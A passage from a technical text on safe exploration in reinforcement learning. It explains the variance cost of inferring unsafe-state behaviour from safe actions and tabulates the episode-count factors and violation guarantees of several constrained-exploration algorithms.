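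The saving depends on which safe actions are available. If their features are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), the agent has to predict the room's behaviour by subtracting the first result from twice the second. The variance is proportional to (1² + 2²)/n = 5/n, so the agent needs almost nine times as many attempts for the same accuracy. If all the safe actions have the same features, the agent cannot make the prediction and has to enter the room.

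### The price of each guarantee

The next table compares each guarantee with unconstrained exploration in the same type of environment, for small ε and ignoring constants and logarithms. The SRF-UCRL row uses RF-UCRL as the baseline and allows costs of up to 1 at each step. In all other rows, the total cost of an episode is at most 1. "None on average" means that, with high probability, every policy the agent plays has an expected cost within the limit.

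| Guarantee | Factor in the number of episodes | Violation during exploration | Later tasks without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy, excess of ε allowed | 1 | no limit | none |
| Safe final policy, no excess allowed | 1/Δ_min² | no limit | constraints with a margin below Δ_min |
| Tabular-SWEET, unconstrained planning | 1/Δ² | none on average | none |
| Tabular-SWEET, new constraint in planning | 1/(Δ²Δ_min²) | none on average | constraints with a margin below Δ_min |
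| Coin toss, unconstrained planning | 1/κ, or about 1/Δ with a better baseline | none on average | none |
| Low-rank-SWEET, new constraint in planning | 1/(κ²Δ²Δ_min²) | none on average | constraints with a margin below Δ_min |
| SRF-UCRL | 1 | about √(ST) + S²AH² | rewards that the agent can reach only by risking an unsafe state |
| ActSafe | no comparable unconstrained bound | none on average | tasks that need a policy beyond m expansions |
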